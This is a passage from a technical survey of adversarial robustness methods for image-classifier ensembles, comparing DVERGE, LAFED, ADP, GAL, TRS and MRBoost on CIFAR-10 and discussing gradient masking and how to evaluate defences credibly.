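Ensemble adversarial training is more closely related, although it produces a single network. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, designed it to fix a flaw in one-step adversarial training. A network trained on one-step attacks against itself can lower its loss either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface near each image so that a single gradient step no longer finds a strong attack. They found this bending on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/256. An adversarially trained Inception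 v3 misclassified 26.6% of images attacked using its own gradient, but 36.3% of images attacked using the gradient of an undefended Inception v4. Adding a small random step before computing the Inception v3's own gradient raised its error to 64.8%.

One remedy is to take many of the attacks from fixed, already trained networks, which the network in training cannot influence. For each batch, either the current network or one of the fixed ones is used to generate adversarial examples, which replace half the images. For Inception ResNet v2, this lowered the error under the worst transferred attack from 34.5% with single-step adversarial training to 27.0%, while clean error rose from 19.8% to 20.2%. Multi-step white-box attacks still defeated the network.

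The variety of the fixed networks mattered surprisingly little. For Inception v3, single-step adversarial training gave a worst-case error of 40.8%. Using two fixed networks reduced it to 34.0%, and adding a third reduced it only to 33.4%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained.

In DVERGE, each member trains on images distilled from the other members, never from itself. All the members change during training, and each learns from the others' current weaknesses, which pushes every pair to develop different weaknesses. Ensemble adversarial training instead pushes one network to differ from several fixed ones.

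### How often attacks still spread between members

Yang and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that all members classified correctly and attacked one member at a time, using 50-step PGD with five random starts at ε = 0.03. In a three-member DVERGE ensemble, 3–6% of the examples that fooled the attacked member also fooled a given other member. In an ADP ensemble, 60–70% did. In a GAL ensemble, more than 80% of examples transferred between two of the three members.

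*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) examined three-member ensembles trained with DVERGE, ADP and TRS and found that no member was robust on its own. It also describes the members of all three ensembles as highly resistant to attacks made against the other members. Yang and colleagues had released the ADP networks, so the contrast with their 60–70% transfer rate suggests that transfer rates depend heavily on the attack used to measure them.

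A low transfer rate also applies only to attacks aimed at one member. When Yang and colleagues attacked the combined output of three DVERGE members at the same budget, accuracy fell to 2.2%.

### Choosing the distillation budget

A larger distillation budget makes the training images harder to classify. When one ordinary ResNet-20 was tested on images distilled from another, its average loss for the correct label was 1.73 at a budget of 0.03, 3.30 at 0.05 and 4.74 at 0.07. A loss of 4.74 corresponds to a probability below 1%, so the two networks share many weaknesses before any diversity training.

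Yang and colleagues trained DVERGE at all three budgets. The transferred attacks in the table come from ordinary ensembles. An image counts as correct only if the ensemble correctly classifies all 30 of its adversarial versions.

| Members | Distillation budget | Clean | Transferred attacks, ε = 0.03 | White-box PGD, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 92.9 | 4.2 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 92.7 | 26.6 | 32.3 |
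| 3 | 0.07 | 91.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 92.3 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 91.5 | 57.2 | 48.9 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 91.3 | 42.8 | 51.9 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 91.1 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 89.2 | 71.3 | 52.4 |

With three members, raising the distillation budget from 0.03 to 0.07 lowered attack transfer between members from 8–10% to 3–6%, and raised accuracy under attacks transferred from outside the ensemble from 4.2% to 53.2%. Transfer between members is evidently a poor predictor of how well the ensemble resists outside attacks. One likely reason is that an attack computed on a whole ensemble picks out patterns common to many networks, which an attack on a single member need not do. The outside test is also much stricter.

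With five or eight members, the largest budget, 0.07, gave the best accuracy under transferred attacks but reduced white-box accuracy. Adversarial examples also transferred often between some pairs of members. In the five-member ensemble, 79% of the second member's adversarial examples fooled the fourth member, and 48% of the fourth member's fooled the second. Yang and colleagues suspect that such pairs explain the drop in white-box accuracy, but they do not know why the pairs arise. They chose a budget of 0.07 for three members and 0.05 for five and eight.

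### Shallow and deep layers

To test whether the choice of layer matters, Yang and colleagues trained four more three-member ensembles, each using one fixed layer for distillation. A ResNet-20 has three blocks of layers followed by an output layer.

| Layer used for distillation | Transferred attacks, ε = 0.03 | White-box PGD, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| End of block 1 (layer 7) | 50.7 | 39.3 |
| End of block 2 (layer 13) | 50.2 | 36.5 |
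| End of block 3 (layer 19) | 32.8 | 31.0 |
| Output (layer 20) | 37.3 | 33.5 |
| Random layer each epoch | 51.0 | 37.4 |

Using deep layers reduced the transfer of adversarial inputs between members the most, but produced less robust ensembles than using shallow layers. Shallow layers made each member somewhat harder to fool on its own, which apparently mattered more in an ensemble of three. Yang and colleagues call this individual robustness surprising and don't explain it.

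Matching the output layer is close to an ordinary targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. The 13-point gap between that row and the first suggests that matching a hidden layer helps. The evidence for picking layers at random is weaker. The random-layer figures are averages of three runs, and the budget table lists 53.2% and 40.0% for the same settings, so the results for random layers and the first two blocks differ by no more than the results of separate runs do.

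### Mixing weaknesses inside the network

Zhuang, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed latent feature diversification (*LAFED*) because DVERGE's members train on very similar images. In the truck example, A learns from the pictures altered for B and C, and B from those altered for A and C, so they share half their pictures. With N members, any two share a fraction (N−2)/(N−1), which is 8/9 for ten members. The remaining pictures also show the same truck. The team passed the training batches of two DVERGE members through a separately trained network and found that its outputs for the two batches had a correlation of 0.94 for a three-member ensemble and 1.0, after rounding, for a ten-member one.

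To test whether similar data leads to shared weaknesses, pairs of networks were trained on half of CIFAR-10 each, with varying numbers of images common to both halves. Adversarial examples transferred between the networks more often as the overlap grew, at attack budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. This supports the general idea, although sharing photographs is a different kind of similarity from training on two perturbations of one photograph.

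LAFED distils images as DVERGE does, then combines them inside the member in training. "Latent" refers to this space of hidden-layer outputs. For member i, it picks another member j and a layer t at random and computes

$$F=\lambda\,f_i^t(z_j)+\frac{1-\lambda}{N-2}\sum_{k\ne i,j}f_i^t(z_k)$$

where z_j is the image distilled from member j. The weight λ is a new random number between 0 and 1 at each step. Member i's remaining layers process the mixture F, and the member learns to give it the source's label. With five members and λ = 0.7, A might train on a mixture that is 70% B's image and 10% each of C's, D's and E's. When B's turn comes, the proportions will be different.

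LAFED also gives each member a different amount of label smoothing, which is meant to make the members' hidden features cluster by class to different degrees. The smoothing factor is 0 for the first member and rises by 0.05 with each additional member, so the fifth trains towards a probability of 0.82 for the correct label.

Fu and colleagues found that smoothing factors above 0.3 can mask gradients, and LAFED passes that level at the eighth member. But masking probably does not explain LAFED's results, because masking cannot help against attacks computed on other networks, and Zhuang and colleagues report similar trends under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients.

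An ablation of LAFED with five members suggests that its label smoothing and mixing both work by treating members differently. Full LAFED kept 55.6% accuracy under white-box PGD at ε = 0.01. Accuracy fell to 51.3% without label smoothing and to 43.2% when every member had the same smoothing, so uniform smoothing was worse than none. Without mixing, accuracy was 46.1%, and mixing with equal weights raised it only to 47.3%.

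### How much LAFED improves on DVERGE

Against transferred attacks at ε = 0.07, an eight-member LAFED ensemble kept 30.1% accuracy and a DVERGE ensemble of the same size kept 9.5%. This comparison favors LAFED because Zhuang and colleagues used a distillation budget of 0.07 for LAFED and 0.05 for DVERGE at this size. When both methods used a budget of 0.07, eight-member ensembles had nearly the same accuracy against transferred attacks at ε = 0.03, with 71.4% for LAFED and 71.3% for DVERGE in the table above. These two figures come from different papers, but the teams used the same attack procedure.

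LAFED's clearer advantage is that it loses less accuracy with the large distillation budget. With a budget of 0.07, its eight-member ensemble had 91.0% clean accuracy and 56.5% accuracy under white-box PGD at ε = 0.01, compared with 89.2% and 52.4% for DVERGE. DVERGE reaches 57.9% in the white-box test with a budget of 0.05, but its accuracy under transferred attacks then falls to 63.6%. LAFED has no such advantage with only three members. Its accuracy under transferred attacks was 48.3%, five points lower than that of the corresponding DVERGE ensemble.

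LAFED benefits from extra members. Going from three to five raised its accuracy under transferred attacks at ε = 0.05 by 29.8 points. In the same experiments, TRS became less robust as the ensemble grew, and ADP failed even on clean images, with accuracy of 64.9% for ten members and 43.3% for fifteen. ADP failed because CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels for each image, and ten or more vectors of nine numbers cannot all be linearly independent, so the determinant that ADP is designed to increase is always zero.

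On CIFAR-100, LAFED did best at every ensemble size tested, including three. Its members still have weaknesses that an attacker who knows their parameters can exploit together. At ε = 0.03, white-box PGD reduced the five-member CIFAR-10 ensemble's accuracy to 11.9%. LAFED's lead over DVERGE is also small when both methods include adversarial training. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that these versions scored 46.0% for LAFED and 44.3% for DVERGE on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

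## How do these ensembles fare against better-informed attackers?

An attacker may know only an ensemble's training images, know both the images and the training method, or have its parameters. Yang and colleagues tested ADP, GAL and DVERGE against all three kinds of attacker, using ensembles of ResNet-20 models and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

### Three levels of knowledge

The least informed attacker trains ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight networks as substitutes and attacks the target with adversarial examples computed on them. A better-informed attacker does the same with substitutes trained by the target's own method. The best-informed attacker runs 50-step PGD on the target itself, from five random starting points.

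For the two transfer attacks, each test image gets 30 altered versions, from five attack runs on each of three substitute ensembles, with two loss functions per run. An ensemble gets credit for an image only if it labels all 30 versions correctly. If each version independently had a 5% chance of fooling the ensemble, it would get credit for only 21% of images (0.95³⁰). Real versions of the same image resemble each other, so the effect is milder, but scores are still lower than in a test with one attack.

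Counting an image as correct only if it is classified correctly under every attack gives lower scores than reporting accuracy under the single most damaging attack, as Kariyappa and Qureshi did. Suppose two attacks each fool 40% of images, with no overlap. Accuracy is 60% under either attack alone, but only 20% against an attacker who tries both. For five GAL-trained ResNet-20s at ε = 0.03, Kariyappa and Qureshi reported 50.0% accuracy, while Yang and colleagues found 33.3%. The attacks also differed, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap.

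The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.03, about the usual budget.

| Ensemble | Members | Clean | Ordinary substitutes | Same-defence substitutes | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 93.9 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| ADP | 3 | 92.8 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ADP | 8 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| GAL | 3 | 88.3 | 39.8 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| GAL | 8 | 92.4 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| DVERGE | 3 | 91.3 | 51.0 | 23.8 | 2.2 |
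| DVERGE | 8 | 91.1 | 65.0 | 32.0 | 10.7 |

GAL and DVERGE clearly help against the least informed attacker. When the attacker trains substitutes with the same defence, however, three-member GAL loses about two thirds of its accuracy and DVERGE about half. Much of their resistance to transferred attacks therefore depends on the attacker using substitutes trained without that defence. Separately trained DVERGE ensembles seem to share similar weaknesses, much as ordinary networks do.

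An attacker with full access to these ensembles fools all of them on most images. The eight-member DVERGE ensemble did best, classifying 10.7% of attacked images correctly, but an adversarially trained ensemble of three classified 48.2% correctly in the same test.

Adding members makes DVERGE more robust against every attacker. It makes GAL less robust against transferred attacks, though GAL's clean accuracy rises by four points. GAL may get worse because geometry limits how far apart the members' gradients can point, which leaves eight members much less room to differ than three.

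### Learning about a defence by querying it

An attacker who doesn't know the training method may still be able to imitate the target. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, studied an attacker who has some of the training images and can submit images to the defended system, but sees only the labels it returns. The attacker trains a substitute model on those labels to copy the target's behaviour, including its mistakes.

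They tested nine defences this way, giving the attacker between 1% and 100% of the training images. They scored each defence by its accuracy under attack minus that of an undefended network under the same attack. ADP did slightly worse than no defence on CIFAR-10 and about the same on Fashion-MNIST. It gained nothing even though the substitute was a small, plain convolutional network, very different from the ResNet-56 members of the CIFAR-10 ensemble.

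ADP did worse than an undefended network despite slightly higher clean accuracy, and Mahmood and colleagues could not explain why. Their particular set-up may be the cause. In the DVERGE experiments, ADP did somewhat better than an ordinary ensemble against transferred attacks at the small budget of ε = 0.01, with 20.9% accuracy compared with 9.6%. By ε = 0.02, both were below 1%.

ADP's failure was common. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 points against this attacker. The two exceptions on CIFAR-10 could both reject an image as suspicious, which also leaves the attacker without a label to learn from.

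### When knowing more appears to hurt the attacker

A better-informed attacker can always use a weaker attacker's method, so an ensemble's true accuracy cannot rise as the attacker learns more. But at ε = 0.02, the measured accuracy of eight-member ADP rose from 0.4% against examples from ordinary substitute models to 4.9% against an attacker with its parameters. The 4.9% figure must therefore be too high.

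Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that ADP may suffer from gradient masking. A second comparison in their results supports that reading. At ε = 0.01, three-member ADP kept 20.9% accuracy against adversarial examples computed on ordinary substitutes and 34.7% against those computed on substitute ADP ensembles. If ADP's gradients mislead attacks, examples computed on one ADP ensemble will be weak even against another.

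GAL and DVERGE show no such reversal at these budgets. Their accuracy falls each time the attacker is given more knowledge, as it should. This removes one reason to doubt the full-access figures, though it doesn't prove that they are accurate.

### How ADP's 30% fell to almost nothing

Pang and colleagues reported that a three-member ADP ensemble kept 30.4% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 0.02. With fifty steps, Yang and colleagues measured 0.4%, and *TRS* reports 0.1%.

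ADP's high score is reproducible when the attack is the same. Dabouei and colleagues also repeated the ADP experiment, and their ensembles kept 31.6% accuracy under the original ten-step attack. This is some evidence against the possibility that both later teams trained poorer versions of ADP, since a new training run can go wrong in ways that ADP's inventors would notice.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the networks that Pang and colleagues had released. At ε = 0.01, where the reported accuracy was 48.4%, adjusting PGD and running it until it converged reduced accuracy to 10%. Repeating the attack from several starting points lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack a few times reduced it to 0%.

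About four fifths of the reported accuracy therefore disappeared because the attack ran to completion. The weak test had also overstated the accuracy of other ensembles. At ε = 0.01, Pang and colleagues reported 23.4% accuracy for an ordinary three-member ensemble, while Yang and colleagues found 1.1%. ADP still led by about eight points in the stronger test (9.3% against 1.1%), but the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues removed that lead too.

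The original evaluation included seven attacks but was less thorough than it looked. Three of them (PGD, BIM and a version of BIM with momentum) are so alike that when one fails the others probably will too, and all three stopped after ten steps. FGSM takes only one step and should always do less damage than these three. The Carlini–Wagner attack and a close relative ran for 1,000 steps, but both use part of their computation to tune an internal setting, and Tramèr and colleagues considered even 1,000 steps low.

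They also point to signs in the original tables that something was wrong. For example, ADP appeared more robust than adversarial training, the strongest defence then known. They compare ADP's 30.4% accuracy at ε = 0.02 with 27.8% for an adversarially trained model. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 27.8% was measured under BIM, and under PGD that model kept 32.8%, a little more than ADP. Their suspicion was still reasonable, since ADP scored higher under FGSM, BIM and the momentum attack.

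Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in ADP's loss function that should cause gradient masking, and expected ordinary attacks to succeed if run properly. They were mostly right. However, a different attack succeeded on images where PGD had failed, which suggests some masking. This is consistent with the resemblance between ADP's entropy term and label smoothing.

### Did the other methods hold up better?

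The later test results for GAL and DVERGE agree much more closely. The table shows accuracy under 50-step PGD by an attacker with full access, as measured in the DVERGE experiments (three members) and in *TRS*.

| Method | DVERGE tests, ε = 0.01 | TRS tests, ε = 0.01 | DVERGE tests, ε = 0.02 | TRS tests, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.3 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GAL | 9.3 | 8.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
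| DVERGE | 37.4 | 37.1 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| TRS | – | 50.5 | – | 15.1 |

The two sets of figures differ by one point at most. They come from the same attack, however, so they could share an error.

Two further checks make a large error less likely for DVERGE and TRS. Yang and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps at ε = 0.01, and DVERGE's accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points. *TRS* also reports results for a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically and uses a different loss. At ε = 0.01, this attack left accuracy practically unchanged for DVERGE (37.6%) and TRS (50.2%), but cut ADP's from 9.0% to 5.5%. Both attacks rely on gradients, so these checks cannot completely rule out gradient masking.

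TRS is thus the most robust of the four against an attacker with full access, and DVERGE is second. The order is the same for transferred attacks at larger budgets. At ε = 0.06, TRS kept over 25% accuracy against attacks transferred from ordinary substitute models, while every other ensemble in that comparison kept less than 6%. But under full access, TRS and DVERGE both misclassify most images even at ε = 0.02, about a third below the usual budget.

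Ensembles built on other ideas of diversity have done no better under re-testing. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, almost all of which had already faced attacks designed for them, and reduced the accuracy of every one. Two of these were ensembles besides ADP:

- In a defence based on error-correcting codes, each member learns to answer a different yes-or-no question about the class, and the ensemble picks the class whose pattern of answers fits best. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%.
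- EMPIR takes a vote among networks that store their numbers with different precision. Its accuracy at the same budget fell to 1.5%. The original paper had reported 13.5% at a budget more than three times as large.

Tramèr and colleagues claim that the published tests could not show whether these techniques work. They don't conclude that the techniques are worthless, but they say a better version would need a much stronger test to prove that it works.

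### An ensemble inside one network

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that builds an ensemble from a single network. It makes several copies of the input image at different resolutions, adds random noise and small shifts, and passes the copies through the network together. Small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers each make a prediction. The defence combines these predictions so that one very confident layer cannot decide the answer alone.

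The "members" here are layers of the same network. Each layer builds on the output of earlier ones, so a perturbation that corrupts an early layer can affect every later layer. In GAL or DVERGE, by contrast, each member has its own parameters from the first layer on, and training pushes the members to differ. Fort and Lakshminarayanan use no diversity penalty and rely instead on layers at different depths already having different weaknesses.

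They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. They also found that attacks on the model tended to produce changes that a person could recognise as the target class. This looked like good evidence that the network had stopped relying on patterns invisible to people.

Later that year, in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues re-evaluated the defence. They found that its randomness and its rule for combining predictions both caused severe gradient masking. Attacks adapted to these two features removed most of the measured robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Recognisable perturbations therefore do not establish robustness, and neither does a good AutoAttack score when a defence has parts that AutoAttack was not built to handle.

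The mistake here was to use an attack that did not suit the defence, whereas running the same attack for longer exposed most of ADP's weakness. This case supports the argument Tramèr and colleagues made in 2020 that *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, "cannot be automated".

### What a credible test includes

The minimum test is now an attack on the whole ensemble, run from several starting points until more steps make no difference, plus at least one attack of a substantially different kind. Mahmood and colleagues add that a defence needs both full-access and adaptive black-box tests, because masked gradients can stop full-access attacks without stopping black-box ones. Guo and colleagues' 2025 tests of AdvEOAP, which used AutoAttack and five other attacks, are an example of this approach. Releasing the trained networks also matters, because it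 lets others distinguish a weak attack from a failed attempt to reproduce the defence.

Another simple way to check whether an attack works is to give it a very large perturbation budget. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten equally common classes. The error-correcting-code ensemble reportedly kept nearly 40% at that budget. Its inventors took the shape of their accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues recognised that an attack that leaves 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 cannot be working properly.

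Even a sound attack gives an incomplete picture if it uses only one budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend a curve of robust accuracy at every budget. They use attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. If d_i is the size of the smallest one found for image i, the curve for n images is

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : d_i>\varepsilon\,\}$$

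Suppose the smallest perturbations found that cause five images to be misclassified have sizes 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04. Accuracy is then 60% at ε = 0.015 and 20% at ε = 0.03, and both figures come from the same set of attacks. Because an attack may miss a smaller perturbation, the true accuracy at any ε may be lower than measured, but not higher.

Which of two defences ranks higher may depend on the perturbation size. In the full-access DVERGE tests, eight-member GAL has higher accuracy than eight-member ADP at ε = 0.01 (38.8% against 12.7%), but ADP leads at ε = 0.03 (2.5% against 0.9%). A table that reported only the usual budget of ε = 0.03 would rank ADP first, even though its 2.5% probably reflects masking.

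Scionis and colleagues found such changes common among the defences they ranked with AutoAttack. On ImageNet, moving away from the standard budget shifted all ten models by at least two places. With limits on the perturbation's total length instead of on each pixel, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. They propose ranking defences by how far each defence's accuracy curve falls below the best accuracy that any of the models achieves at each budget. That avoids an arbitrary choice of ε, but someone who knows which budget matters for their application will still want the accuracy at that budget.

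They also measure how close a test comes to the worst case. For each image, they take the smallest perturbation found by any attack in a large pool, and call the resulting curve the *attack frontier*. The score for one attack, or for a cheaper selection of attacks, is

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{R-A}{R-A^*}$$

where A is the area under its curve, A\* is the area under the frontier, and R is clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. With clean accuracy of 0.9 and a frontier that reaches zero at ε = 0.04, R is 0.036. If A\* is 0.012 and A is 0.016, the score is 0.020/0.024, or 0.83. A score of 1 means that the test found everything the full pool could find.

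AutoAttack gives no such figure, so high accuracy against it may mean either a strong defence or a weak attack. On 13 defences held out for testing, groups of attacks chosen by this score matched or beat AutoAttack on up to ten under a limit on the change to each pixel, and on at least 12 under a limit on the total length of the change.

The frontier is still only as reliable as the pool of attacks used to build it. If a defence misleads every attack in the pool, they will all produce similar curves that are too high, and a test that needs little compute can score 1 relative to the frontier. The ten-step attacks on ADP, for example, gave quite similar results.

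## Does diversity add anything to adversarial training?

Against an attacker with full access, adversarially trained ensembles are far more robust than ensembles trained only for diversity. Anyone who needs protection from such an attacker will start from adversarial training, so diversity is useful to them only if it improves on that.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed perturbation of each training image:

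$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For each batch, PGD holds the parameters θ fixed and searches for a perturbation δ that raises the loss, typically in ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Training then holds δ fixed and updates θ to lower the loss. PGD computes the next batch's perturbations against the updated network. It only approximates the inner maximum, which is the highest loss any perturbation within the budget can produce, and one-step adversarial training showed that a poor approximation is risky.

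An ensemble offers a choice of what to attack during training. One option is to attack each member separately, so that member k trains on its own worst perturbation δ_k. The other is to attack the averaged prediction f̄ and train every member on the same image:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(\bar f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Attacking each member separately during training makes all of them robust individually. Li and colleagues object that this neglects the weaknesses of the ensemble as a whole, which a white-box attacker will look for. Attacking the whole ensemble covers those weaknesses, but each member faces a weaker attack. If eight members have gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, a perturbation aimed at all of them raises each member's loss at only 1/√8, or 35%, of the rate of an equally long perturbation aimed at that member alone.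 If the gradients are identical, the two attacks are the same.

### Adding DVERGE

Yang and colleagues combined the two methods by adding their losses. Each member i minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{j\ne i}\mathcal L_i\big(x'_{j,l},\,y_s\big)+\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L_i\big(x_s+\delta,\,y_s\big)$$

The first term is the DVERGE loss on images distilled from the other members, and the second is ordinary adversarial training on the source image. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for ensembles of ResNet-20s with λ = 1, averaged over three runs. The transferred attacks come from ordinary substitute ensembles.

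| Members | Training | Clean | Transferred, ε = 0.03 | Transferred, ε = 0.07 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Adversarial | 77.2 | 73.2 | 62.7 | 69.1 | 48.2 |
| 3 | With DVERGE | 81.4 | 75.3 | 62.6 | 71.4 | 44.1 |
| 5 | Adversarial | 78.6 | 73.8 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 48.5 |
| 5 | With DVERGE | 83.4 | 76.6 | 61.7 | 73.2 | 42.2 |
| 8 | Adversarial | 79.4 | 74.9 | 63.9 | 70.9 | 48.9 |
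| 8 | With DVERGE | 85.0 | 76.8 | 57.9 | 72.3 | 40.8 |

In an eight-member ensemble, adding DVERGE to adversarial training raises clean accuracy by 5.6 points but lowers accuracy under white-box attack by 8.1 points at the usual perturbation budget. The combination is slightly more accurate than adversarial training alone at ε = 0.01, but less accurate from ε = 0.02. It is also 1.9 points more accurate against transferred attacks at ε = 0.03, but this comes from its higher clean accuracy. The attacks reduce its accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 4.5 for adversarial training alone. They are also a mild test, because Mądry and colleagues found that attacks from ordinary networks transfer poorly to adversarially trained targets.

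Yang and colleagues attribute this trade-off to limited capacity. An ensemble of a given size can learn only so many features, so learning robust ones leaves less room for varied non-robust ones. The non-robust features raise clean accuracy and, because they differ between members, give some protection against transferred attacks. But an attacker with full access to the ensemble can still exploit them.

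A simpler explanation for the steeper trade-off in larger ensembles may be the loss function. The DVERGE term is a sum over the other members, so it has two parts in an ensemble of three and seven in an ensemble of eight, while the adversarial term always counts once. Yang and colleagues point this out. When they halved λ for eight members, clean accuracy fell and robustness to larger perturbations rose. Keeping the same balance between the two terms as in the three-member ensemble would require a λ of about 0.29. Capacity may still matter, but testing that would require larger members, and all of these are ResNet-20s.

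Some of the difference in the table may also come from the attack used in training. Yang and colleagues attacked the whole ensemble in plain adversarial training but each member separately in the combination, because those choices worked best for each method. Stopping the evaluation attack too early is unlikely to explain the results, since running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 50 at ε = 0.01 left the combination's accuracy unchanged.

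With plain adversarial training, increasing the ensemble from three members to eight raises white-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 by only 0.7 points, so there seems to be plenty of room for a method that makes the extra members more useful.

### Adding ADP or GAL

Pang and colleagues combined ADP with adversarial training on an ensemble of three ResNet-20s. Half of each batch was adversarial examples, with budgets drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.05. When they trained with PGD, ADP raised accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2% under PGD at ε = 0.02, and from 43.2% to 52.8% under FGSM at ε = 0.04. The test attacks took at most ten steps, as in the evaluation of ADP whose results later failed to hold up. Mild gradient masking could explain why the gain was much larger against FGSM, a one-step attack, than against PGD.

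Stronger tests are less favourable. In the experiments on AdvEOAP, adversarial training with ADP did worse than adversarial training with no diversity reward.

Kariyappa and Qureshi added GAL to ensemble adversarial training, which does not solve the min-max problem above because its attacks come from a fixed network. Five four-layer networks became more robust to transferred attacks and less accurate on clean images, like the ResNet-20s described earlier. Their accuracy under the worst attack at ε = 0.03 rose from 59.9% to 66.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.9% to 80.5%. At ε = 0.09, their accuracy under the worst attack rose more, from 38.6% to 54.2%. All these attacks were transferred from substitutes, so the results do not show whether GAL helps against an attacker with full access.

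### Building the ensemble one member at a time

Diversity penalties make members differ, in the hope that this makes the ensemble robust. Boosting, an older family of methods, instead adds members one by one and trains each new one on what the existing ensemble gets wrong. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces MRBoost, a boosting method that tries to maximise the smallest *margin* over all training images and all allowed perturbations. The margin is the share of the vote for the correct label minus the largest share for any wrong label.

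One method trains the ensemble as a game between an attacker and a learner. The attacker assigns weights to combinations of image, wrong label and perturbation, giving the most weight to those the current ensemble handles worst. The learner then adds the classifier that performs best on the weighted combinations, and the attacker adjusts the weights.

The theory describes when an ensemble can be robust even though its members are not. Suppose an image from a two-class problem has three possible perturbations, and each of three classifiers is wrong on a different one. Every classifier can be fooled, but a majority vote is always right. However the attacker weights the perturbations, at least one classifier is wrong on no more than a third of the total weight. Zhang and colleagues prove that a condition of this kind is sufficient. If some available classifier beats guessing by a fixed amount,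 whatever the weights, the ensemble with the largest margin will classify every attacked training image correctly. They also prove that no other boosting framework can guarantee this under a weaker condition. An earlier method, which they call RobBoost, requires classifiers that are right under all perturbations of an image at once, and none of the three in the example meets that requirement.

The guarantee is much weaker in practice. The bound on the shortfall from the best possible margin is proportional to the number of pixel values and to 1/√T, where T is the number of members. With 3,072 pixel values and five members, the bound is far above 1, the largest possible margin. The version for neural networks also replaces the weighted collection with one perturbation per image, found by attacking the average of all the members so far, including the one in training. Its loss has an extra term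 that lowers the scores of wrong labels.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Their experiment included a baseline of equal size.

| Model | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, adversarial training | 82.1 | 51.0 |
| Five ResNet-18s, trained jointly | 82.6 | 51.7 |
| One ResNet-152 of similar total size | 82.7 | 52.3 |
| Five ResNet-18s, RobBoost | 82.8 | 53.3 |
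| Five ResNet-18s, MRBoost | 86.2 | 54.4 |

MRBoost improves clean accuracy by 3.6 points and accuracy under attack by 2.7 points over joint training of the same five networks. Unlike DVERGE, it improves both. Its new loss accounts for some of the gain, since the loss alone raised a single ResNet-18's accuracy under attack by 0.9 points.

The rest probably doesn't come from making members as different as possible. In the best version, each new network starts from the parameters of the previous one, which should make the networks more alike. Starting from random parameters gave 54.1% accuracy under attack, slightly less than the 54.4% in the table.

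The main weakness is that Zhang and colleagues tested the ensembles only with PGD, which can overstate robustness. When they ran AutoAttack on single networks, one trained with GAIR, a method that gives some training images more weight, kept 44.0% accuracy, compared with 59.0% under 100-step PGD. Nothing suggests that MRBoost has a gap this large, but a lead of 2.7 points is small enough that a better attack could change it.

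Zhang and colleagues also broke an earlier ensemble inspired by boosting, which picked one of two networks at random for each image. The first network had undergone adversarial training, and the second had trained only on adversarial examples made for the first. The ensemble kept 60.7% accuracy under its inventors' attack but only 37.4% under an attack designed for the pair. Adversarial examples made for the first network alone had left 54.6%. The second network had learned to resist little besides attacks on the first, so adding it gave the attacker an easier target. DVERGE without adversarial training has a similar weakness.

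### Why should two robust networks beat one?

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, look for a theoretical reason to combine adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training makes a network's output change slowly as the image changes, which protects the network from small perturbations but makes it hard to separate similar images from different classes.

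They call such images an *ambiguous pair* if they are so close that the probability a network gives any label can differ between them by at most 1/J, for some number J above 2. A network confident enough to give one image's correct label a probability of at least 0.5 + 1/J must also give that label at least 0.5 on the other image. The label is wrong there, so the network misclassifies the other image.

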